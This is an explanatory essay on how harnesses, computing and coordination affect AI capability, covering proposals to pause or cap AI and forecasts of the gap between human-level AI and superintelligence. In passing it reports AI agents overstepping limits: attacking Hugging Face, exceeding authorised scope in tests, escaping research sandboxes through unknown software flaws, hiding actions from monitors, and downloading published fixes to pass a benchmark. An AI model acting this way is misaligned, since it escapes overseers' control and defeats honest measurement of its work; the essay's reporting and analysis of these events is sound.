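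The same weights produced both scores on the same day, so the difference between them is not progress over time, though it is easy to mistake for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol had used the Standard harness. With that harness, the improvement from Sol to Astra was from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still very large.

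OpenAI had already found that the older model could score much higher with two settings enabled. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on those games. By that estimate, the two settings raised Sol from about a quarter of the average tester's score to about four-fifths.

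Whether that counts as drift depends on how one defines the model's original level. OpenAI trains its models with this kind of memory and provides it in ChatGPT, so arguably Sol was capable of 38 per cent all along and the first test underestimated it. ARC Prize uses stricter conditions because it expects a future AGI to solve the games with the same minimal interface as every other model. But anyone who used the first score to predict what customers could do with Sol would have been badly wrong.

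People other than a model's developer can improve its harness. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, says that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with it, compared with 30.16 per cent on ARC Prize's leaderboard. Strands Agents is reporting on its own product, and a harness tuned to one set of games may not help much elsewhere.

### Why new software often adds little

On ordinary programming work, changing the harness usually makes much less difference. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three widely used harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair. Because scores vary by chance, they also repeated runs with the same model and harness. At the median, switching harness changed the outcome on 13 per cent of the 45 hardest tasks, and so did repeating the run. No harness was consistently best. Where they had enough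 tasks to measure the difference between two harnesses precisely, it was at most two to five points.

There were exceptions. With one model, the OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points below the others, partly because it did not continue answers that had reached a length limit. But with another model it scored 14 points above one of the other harnesses. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) supports the main result. In its test of three models and three harnesses on 642 programming tasks, the harness explained 0.3 per cent of the variation in success, the model 2.7 per cent and the task 32 per cent.

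Other studies find large effects. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison by Starace in which the choice of harness changed one model's score by up to 28 points on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the starting point, because a harness that cuts a model off from its tools or memory leaves more room for improvement than one that already works. In a study that Liu and Han describe, the same harness scored 19.1 per cent when minimally connected to the benchmark and 73.4 per cent when fully connected.

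Stronger models may also depend less on the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compiles results in which GPT-4o scores from 23.2 to 38.8 per cent depending on the harness, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 score from 73.2 to 77.6 per cent. The comparison is rough, since it treats two Claude models as one and the higher scores have less room to rise.

New tools can also raise a score without making the system better at the work. When Liu and Han let agents use the web in early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from the code-sharing site GitHub in 71 per cent of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off web access. An employer might be glad of an agent that finds existing solutions, but its score would be weak evidence of how well it handles problems nobody has solved.

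### More computing and more copies

An owner can also use more computing power on each question. With the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5 per cent at low effort to 62.7 per cent at maximum, although it scored higher with no reasoning than with a little. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that the gains from longer reasoning typically level off.

Computing also gets cheaper, so the same budget buys more reasoning each year. In Genewein and colleagues' estimate, most of the fall in cost comes from more efficient algorithms, many of which need a new model. But an old model can always benefit from better hardware. On their figures, hardware improvements would provide about 11 times as much computing for the same money after six years, enough to generate 11 answers to a question instead of one.

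Extra answers help only if something can pick out the good ones. In programming, an automatic test may do so. Without a reliable check, the owner can take a majority vote among many copies, which works if the copies make different mistakes. To test this, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, had 30 agents built from two Claude models attempt the same 55 software repairs. The average agent failed on 36 per cent of them. If the failures had been independent and equally likely on every task, a majority vote would have been right about 93 per cent of the time. But a majority of the agents failed on 23 of the 55 tasks, so the vote was right on only 58 per cent, no better than a typical agent.

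The agents had similar weaknesses because they came from one family of models, and models from different companies might do better together. Extra copies can still do more work, as an organisation of human-level systems would, but on a single hard question they mostly repeat one another's mistakes.

### Where the gains run out

A model can also rewrite its own harness. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three models whose weights stayed fixed. Each model started with a minimal harness and attempted a set of tasks. The researchers' software grouped its failures by cause, and the model proposed small changes to the harness to address them. A change was kept only if it improved results on one set of tasks without lowering them on another. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work done through typed computer commands, the models' success rates on tasks whose details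 they had not seen rose as follows.

| Model | Minimal harness | After its own changes |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8% | 38.1% |
| GLM-5 | 42.9% | 57.1% |

Many of the changes were simple habits, such as creating the required file early or not repeating a command that had failed. The gains may be slightly overstated, because the choice of which changes were kept depended partly on scores on the unseen tasks. More importantly, the harness was minimal, so there were easy improvements to find.

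Ord expects such gains to run out soon, because the harness is only a small part of what makes an AI system capable. He thinks the loop is very unlikely to take off if the weights stay fixed. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove a simple version of this. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and a particular model can never exceed 0.8, whatever software surrounds it. If it starts at 0.5, its future improvements can add up to at most 0.3. It could keep improving forever, but the gains would have to shrink towards zero.

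The proof assumes that a ceiling exists and does not show how high it is. There is some evidence that mature harnesses are near one. Liu and Han cite a study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues in which 35 consecutive releases of one harness did not significantly improve a fixed model's performance but nearly doubled the amount of text it processed. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found that agents gained less from each further round of revising their own work. But human programmers' revisions also tailed off in the years before AI tools, so this pattern does not show that a fixed model was the cause.

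They also qualify Ord's conclusion. Freezing the model guarantees that the system will eventually reach a ceiling, but its behaviour may still change before then. An agent might write a program for testing its own repairs, keep it, and then solve problems that it previously had no way to check. They propose adding such abilities to a harness one at a time and measuring how many more tasks the same model can solve, but they have not run this experiment. The ceiling also does not apply if the model is good enough at AI research to train a better one, though the improvement is then in the successor rather than the original model.

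### Changes that lower or redirect ability

Users of an online service may notice a model getting worse. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They reported that its accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent.

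Narayanan and Kapoor objected that these results showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. The first draft of the study had asked only about primes. When they tried composite numbers too, they found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", so neither was working out the answer. The June version had also started putting formatting marks around its code, which the test counted as a failure even if the code was correct. The criticism is convincing about ability, but a company whose software relied on the old format would still have had to repair that software. OpenAI had put a new version behind the same name, so neither version had drifted on its own.

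Fine-tuning can improve a model in one setting and make it worse in another. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when run in a different one. The original models' scores varied far less between harnesses.

Changing the harness can also affect how well a model follows rules. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on banking conduct rules, with 156 cases for each combination of model and harness. One Qwen model handled 93.6 per cent of cases correctly in a harness that included a reviewer, and 82.1 per cent in one where it had to search for the bank's policy. It scored highest of the four in the first harness and lowest in the second, though the differences between models were small enough to be due to chance. Another model did about equally well in every harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability*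 (2026) points out that a new harness can change which tasks a system solves without changing how many, so an overall score can hide the effect.

### Whether tools turn into agents

Some proposals for limiting AI depend on keeping it a tool. In this debate, a tool works out the best action and shows it to a person, while an agent carries out the action itself. The same model can do either, so turning a tool into an agent may take no more than new software around the model.

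The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will push people to make this change. His first reason is economic. Waiting for people slows an automated process, as it does in AI research, so a trading firm whose program needs a person's approval for each trade is at a severe disadvantage. As the program improves, the person accounts for a larger share of the delay and becomes less useful as a check. In chess played by teams of people and computers, the people at first chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 games were increasingly lost through human mistakes, including slips of the mouse.

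His second reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to examine, how long to work on a problem and when to use a search engine will learn more from the same resources than one that waits for a person to supply everything. Branwen adds that an agent can always do what a tool does by choosing not to act, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. But he acknowledges that the agent needs enough experience to learn when not to act. The argument also leaves out the harm from an agent's mistakes, which in fields such as surgery may be greater than the harm from waiting for approval.

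Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed a different future in which general ability belongs to a large collection of services rather than to one agent. Each service would have a bounded task, such as translating documents, designing machine parts, or developing new services as people need them. Drexler argued that broad abilities are best built by combining focused ones, and that pressure to perform well sharpens a system's focus on its task. He also thought that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. In his account, agents are one kind of product among many, and progress does not depend on them.

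The market has so far supported Branwen's view that people want agents. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra as a model people can delegate tasks to and as the best at operating a computer. TNW reports that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sell harnesses as separately priced products. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, published by If Anyone Builds It to accompany a book warning about superintelligence, also says that companies make their systems more agent-like because users want it.

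But the design of these products follows much of Drexler's picture. A coding agent is a fixed model surrounded by separate tools, and it normally works on a task a person has set and stops when the task is done. People at OpenAI still choose its research priorities, even though its agents carry out tasks that take days. Drexler could therefore say that companies are selling bounded services that happen to use agents, and that they have automated the work while people still decide the strategy.

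However, a system given a limited task can still overstep its limits. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when facing a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra never did so on the same test. This is encouraging, but the result comes from the company that sells the model.

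Even if Drexler is right that each service can keep to its task, AI as a whole would not stay at human level. He expected the services together to perform nearly every task at a superintelligent level, including developing other services.

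## Whether people could hold AI at human level

If nothing in the technology keeps AI at human level, people would have to keep it there by agreement or by law. Several researchers have proposed ways to stop or slow AI's progress toward superintelligence, and since September 2026 the heads of some AI companies have too. Their proposals set different limits, few of them exactly at human level.

### Where the proposals draw the line

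In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes stopping before human level. Nobody would build a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, though an AI could have any two. A program that designs proteins better than any chemist is intelligent but not general, and a chatbot that waits for instructions can be general and intelligent without being autonomous. Aguirre calls such systems "Tool AI" and thinks they could transform medicine and science. Governments would enforce this limit by capping the computing power used to train and run AI, partly through locks built into the chips. Developers who combined all three properties would be liable for any harm, even if they had been careful.

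Aguirre sets his limit this early because he expects AI capability to accelerate out of control once machines match people at AI research. A society that allowed human-level AI would have to restrain systems that could already build their successors. But his limit has become harder to maintain since he proposed it in March 2025, because companies now sell general-purpose agents that do long tasks without supervision.

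Other proposals would let AI become useful for research and then slow its development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead. He also expects AI to be one of the best defences against dangerous AI. He would let AI help with AI research but rule out "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without human involvement or understanding.

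OpenAI would set the limit even higher. In *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which assumes that someone will build it.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would stop much sooner. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. One of the deals he suggests, Plan S, is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. If talks failed and China seemed determined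 to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

Much of this disagreement is about how long it would take to make superintelligence safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower progress, even if AI helped with the safety research. If a year or two were enough, it might be worth having human-level AI do that research. If it took ten years, people would have to go that long without using the same systems to build better ones.

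Luuk would restrict what AI systems may do and what information they can reach, without limiting their intelligence. In his simulation of a digital field, a highly intelligent agent made every discovery 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When a tenth of the discoveries needed slow official approval, its advantage fell to 2.8 times, because both agents had to wait. Such checkpoints could reduce the effects of superintelligence without preventing it. But they work only if the AI can't get round them, and OpenAI's agents have already escaped from restricted environments by finding previously unknown software flaws.

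### What a cap on training leaves out

AI chips come from a few companies, and large data centres are hard to hide, so computing power is easier to police than ideas. But a cap on it does nothing about the other part of effective compute, the efficiency of algorithms. If algorithms become g times as efficient each year, then after t years the largest legal training run has

effective compute = cap × g^t

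Genewein and colleagues put g at about 3 and cite one estimate of 6. The lowest published estimate, for small models, is 1.5. For comparison, xAI trained Grok-3, released in February 2025, with an estimated 23 times as much computing power as OpenAI had used for GPT-4 two years earlier.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain after three years under a fixed cap | Time to gain 23-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 3.4-fold | 7.7 years |
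| 3-fold | 27-fold | 2.9 years |
| 6-fold | 216-fold | 1.7 years |

At the middle rate, developers under a fixed cap would gain more effective compute in three years than Grok-3 gained over GPT-4 from extra computing power alone. Algorithms also improved between the two models, so repeating the whole step under the cap would take longer. If they improved threefold a year then too, it would take almost five years. Even so, AI would keep improving under a law that held training runs at today's size.

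Lowering the cap on chips could cancel the gains from better algorithms, but the cap would soon be very low. If it started at 100,000 chips running for three months, and algorithms improved threefold a year, it would have to fall to about 3,700 chips after three years and to two after ten. Inspectors could find a secret data centre, but they could hardly find two chips in somebody's office.

The threefold rate might not last under such a cap, because developers would have to give up their largest experiments and some improvements seem to work only in large models. If progress slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the limit after ten years would still be about 1,700 chips, which is much easier to police. But AI that does AI research could raise the rate. A falling cap is therefore best seen as a way to gain an unknown number of years.

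A cap on training also leaves people free to improve finished models by giving them better tools and more computing power when they run. Aguirre's limit on the computing power used to run AI would restrict this, but Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to run a given level of AI falls at least fourfold a year. Prices have fallen faster. In March 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50-fold.

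Any limit would also have to cover the companies just behind the leaders. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On either estimate, if only the leading American companies stopped, others could catch up within about a year. A later law also couldn't recall every copy of a model whose weights had already been published.

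### Limiting research instead

Because better algorithms come from research, some proposals would restrict research. Lifland favours a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research and development. The cap would cover both experiments and AI systems that do research, since both run on chips. A limit on single training runs would miss most of this computing, because final training uses only a small part of it, at least at OpenAI.

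A research cap would slow algorithmic progress but not stop it, because people could still have ideas and test them on small models. The cap would also need inspectors who could tell research from ordinary use, but an agent fixing a customer's software and one improving a training program may look much the same from outside the data centre.

Amodei proposes a waiting period instead. A company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait. In Ord's model of self-improvement, this would lengthen the generation time. Lifland supports the idea but calculates that it would not delay AI by much, even under the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

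| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are medians, and Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain. The second delay is longer than the first, so the rule would add perhaps a few months between the two milestones. The extra time would help people test each model, but the rule would not hold AI at either level.

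OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants to limit the result of training, whatever method a company uses. His measure is perplexity, which shows how badly a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. If this is the natural logarithm, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37 per cent, and 0.76 means about 47 per cent. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives GPT-3.5 a score of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and links scores below 0.8 with transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity.

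Pachocki wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will go below until they can monitor AI well enough, for example with a better method than reading a model's written reasoning. They would then agree on the next limit. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he expects new abilities to appear at scores between 0.68 and 0.7, though OpenAI doesn't know what those abilities will be.

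A limit of this kind would address the main weakness of a computing cap, because better algorithms lower the score just as more chips do. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes a METR employee who makes this point but doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure. One problem is that OpenAI calculated its scores on its own private code, so rivals would need a shared set of text to compare results. Another is that the score describes a model before the later training and tools that make it more useful.

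Developers might have little time to agree to hold AI at human level. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken almost three years at the old rate but takes less than five months at the new one. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investment in research and computing, and only part of it to automation. Pachocki thinks AI research could lead to a rapid series of further advances as soon as 2027.

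### Why each developer is tempted to go on

Developers may fail to stop even if they would all prefer to. Suppose two of them, A and B, can each hold AI at human level or race ahead. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is, first for A and then for B.

| | B holds | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held.

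The payoffs change if the developers are afraid of what they are building. If A thinks it would probably lose control of a superintelligence, racing alone might be worth only 2. A would then prefer to hold as long as it thought B was more likely than not to hold too. Developers like these don't need punishments, but each needs to know what the other is doing. OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position, and that it does not know what standards its rivals apply.

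Developers who still want to win need a reason to expect that cheating will fail. Suppose A races, and B detects this with probability d and then races too. A gets 1 if B catches it and 4 if not, which averages 4 − 3d. Holding gives A 3, so it is the better choice if d is more than one third. If racing alone gives A 10 instead of 4, B has to catch cheating more than about 78 per cent of the time.

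Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. That would increase the reward for cheating, and verification would have to be most reliable when a cheater could pull ahead fastest. They want governments to develop verification tools before they need them, along with a speed limit on capabilities and the option to shut down dangerous experiments. Stan quotes their warning that once an explosion begins, "the window for action may close".

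Verification is easiest for large numbers of chips and hardest for algorithms, which a researcher can remember and take to another company. Independent evaluators who work inside the companies could see more. Amodei wants the law to require them, and Anthropic has started working with some. Inspecting a foreign rival would be much harder. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

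Amodei and Lifland draw different conclusions from the rivalry with China. Amodei wants to pursue coordination while keeping export controls on chips, and thinks American companies can slow down as far as their lead allows. Lifland replies that the lead is far too short for the years of work he thinks necessary, so the United States will probably need an agreement. If he is right about how long the work will take, a slowdown in the United States alone can't hold AI at human level for long enough.

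### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have paused some of their own work several times. OpenAI first did so after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and again after a second escape. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describe the August pause, and Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* describes a model that OpenAI shelved.

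| What stopped | How long | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | OpenAI resumed, but held back its largest planned run until 28 August |
| Training and most internal use of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | OpenAI fixed flaws that its own agents had found |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | OpenAI shelved it | GPT-6.2 Astra was out by 19 November |
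| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, from November to January 2027 | Anthropic will decide in January |

The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in the software, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws, restricted network access and resumed training. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, had separately found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched the weaknesses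 affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was a real commercial sacrifice, but it did not last long. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* lists GPT-6.2 Astra among the new models available by 19 November, along with Claude Fable 5.2 and two Google models. GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index.

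Anthropic had its own partial pauses in the summer, when it stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its models and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning exercises for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* in August. On 12 September, Amodei published the first *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside companies, a pace governed jointly by democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China. By that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had spoken against a slowdown two days earlier.

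The American government did not join them. President Trump said later that month that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The government can block a release for a few weeks. Parekh writes that in June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. Stopping research inside several companies for years would be much harder.

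Anthropic announced a new rule and the delay to its training run on 30 November. It wants time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour follows what its developers intend. Smaller research projects continue, and Anthropic will postpone the run again if its safeguards are not good enough in January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

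Under the new rule, when an Anthropic model advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it to improve later models. It can still use the model for safety and security research during that time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer.

Lifland calculates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because research continues during the delay, and researchers can apply what they learn to the training run. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since a delay that shrinks a company's lead may hardly slow AI as a whole.

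The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks slowing down is the wrong aim. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who ought to stop the car. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level. Waiting 14 days after each would add 12 weeks. The comparison is convincing if the danger is close and nobody can see it coming. Amodei would answer that other developers will not stop, and that slowing down gives Anthropic time to look for danger.

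Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word for the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the run begin. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing prospectus, filed on 26 October. The post concludes that the company did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk. But Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work during the 14 days. A rival in the two-developer game would want better evidence before it agreed to hold.

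In each of these pauses, the company stopped to repair its security or improve its safeguards, not to keep AI at a fixed level, and it decided for itself when it was ready to continue. The pauses show that developers will give up weeks of progress, and sometimes a product, when they think a system is unsafe. To hold AI at human level, they would have to give up years of progress on systems that seemed to be working well, while trusting their rivals to do the same. Amodei's proposed law would at least move part of the decision to a public authority, which could block training or deployment when a model's safeguards did not match its abilities.

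## Estimating how long the interval lasts

Nobody has yet seen AI go from human level to superintelligence, so every estimate of how long the interval lasts is a judgement or the output of a model. The estimates differ widely. One forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance that a similar interval lasts less than three years, while the median AI researcher in a large survey gave a 60 per cent chance that it lasts less than thirty years.

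### Surveys, a model and a forecasting site

The oldest estimates come from surveys. In Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025, first published about ten years earlier), experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after human-level AI. Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median respondent gave a 60 per cent chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within 30 years of human-level AI. In the first edition, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), AI Impacts asked instead about a dramatic speed-up in technological progress. The median chance was 20 per cent within two years of human-level AI and 80 per cent within 30.

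The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead simulates the process in three stages. In the first, AI becomes an automated coder, able to replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company. In the second, it matches the best human researcher in research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. In the third, it improves itself without human help until it nears the limits of intelligence.

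The length of the third stage depends mainly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. With the model's median settings, and no gains from extra computing power or better coding, each doubling of the research speed-up takes 20 per cent longer than the last. In 38 per cent of simulations the doublings get shorter, and in 17 per cent each takes at most about 70 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took a year, ten doublings would take 26 years in the median case, and just over three years if each took 70 per cent as long as the one before. The full model is less extreme because it includes growth in computing power, but its results still range from a third stage of a few months to an explosion that stalls until more chips arrive.

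Lifland, who helped build the model, expects faster progress than the model predicts. He thinks AI will automate some chip design and production, which the model leaves out, and that companies with plentiful AI labour will choose research that needs fewer experiments. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he put his median at two years and his 80th percentile at ten years or a bit more.

The Metaculus question *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) is about the time between a "weak" AGI and superintelligence. A companion question is about a superintelligent oracle, a system that answers questions.

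| Method and date | Interval starts with | Interval ends with | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey, first published 2014–16 | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Less than 30 years |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2022 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | Machines vastly better at all professions | 60% chance within 30 years |
| AI Futures Project simulation, December 2025 | Automated coder | AI much better than the best people at virtually everything | 26% chance within 1 year, 43% within 3 |
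| Lifland's adjusted view, December 2025 | As above | As above | 30% chance within 1 year, 60% within 3 |
| Lifland's interview, published August 2026 | As above | As above | Median 2 years |
| Metaculus, 332 forecasters, October 2025 | Weak AGI | Superintelligent AI | Median 32.6 months |
| Metaculus, 240 forecasters, October 2025 | Weak AGI | Superintelligent oracle | Median 22.4 months |

The main Metaculus figure fell from 42.2 months in November 2024, when casens's question had 283 forecasters, to 29.9 months in July 2025.

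### Arrival dates

Most published forecasts estimate when AI will reach a milestone, not how long it will take to get from one to the next. One example is the survey that AI Impacts published in September 2026, with answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the 1,580 respondents' forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey. The equivalent date for machines that can take over every occupation was 2098. Neither milestone is superintelligence, so the 56-year gap between them is not an estimate of the interval, and nor is the 69-year gap in the 2023 survey.

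Even with the right milestones, subtracting one median date from another can give the wrong length. In his interview, Lifland gave median dates of about 2032 for the automated coder and about 2035 for AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, but his median for the time between them was only 1.25 years.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose three futures are equally likely. In the first, the automated coder arrives in 2028 and the next milestone follows one year later, in 2029. In the second, the coder arrives in 2032 and the next milestone follows eight years later, in 2040. In the third, the coder arrives in 2036 and the next milestone follows one year later, in 2037. The median dates for the two milestones are 2032 and 2037, which are five years apart, even though the wait is only one year in two of the three futures.

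A prediction market can combine the date AGI arrives and the time from AGI to superintelligence in a single probability. Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?*, a play-money market with very few traders, at one point gave a 20 per cent chance that AI would go within six months from AGI to a superintelligence that transforms society, and would do so before 2030. If the traders put the chance of AGI arriving early enough at 50 per cent, they were giving such a rapid change a 40 per cent chance once AGI existed, and if they put it at 25 per cent, they were giving the change an 80 per cent chance.

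News reports usually give only the date when superintelligence is expected. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that experts think it may arrive as soon as next year. On that forecast, the interval would last less than about a year if human-level AI does not exist yet, or one to two years if it has existed since February 2026, as Chen and his co-authors believe.

### Why the lengths disagree

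Metaculus measures its interval from the first weakly general AI. In late October 2025, its median date for that milestone was September 2027, while forecasters answering a stricter question by Anthony (2020) expected the first general AI in June 2033. Adding 32.6 months to the earlier date puts superintelligence in the middle of 2030, three years before general AI. Different people answered the questions, and medians don't add up exactly, but the 32.6-month estimate clearly doesn't apply to the stricter kind of AGI. By July 2026, the two forecast dates were August 2028 and October 2032, still more than four years apart.

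The automated coder is a narrow starting point too, because it does not directly measure skills outside programming. The researchers in AI Impacts' survey started from a much later point, when machines already do everything better than people. That later start should make their interval shorter than Lifland's, so it cannot explain why they expected a much longer one. If the risk were the same each year, their 60 per cent chance over 30 years would mean only a 9 per cent chance within three years.

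The estimate depends just as much on the end point. The AI Futures Project requires a superintelligence to be twice as far above the best people as the best people are above the median professional. In chess, a professional has about 2,200 Elo points and the record is 2,882, a gap of 682, so the standard is 1,364 points above the record. Programs gained 47 points a year after overtaking people, and at that rate they would take 29 years to get from the record to the standard. But if the distance is measured in the odds of beating a professional, the standard is only about 190 points above the record, and programs would reach it in four years. Using DeepMind's comparison with tens of thousands of experts would lead to yet another estimate.

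Some forecasts also leave out deliberate slowdowns. The AI Futures Project's three-stage model doesn't include a decision to stop, but Metaculus forecasters have to consider one because their question is about what will happen. A slowdown could outweigh every other difference between the forecasts. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project describes as a recommendation and not a prediction, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. How much of this delay lengthens the interval depends on whether they act before or after AI reaches human level.

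Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Even a single model can give widely varying forecasts, depending on the values chosen for its parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Changing one of them, which determines whether each doubling of AI's time horizon is easier than the last, can move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

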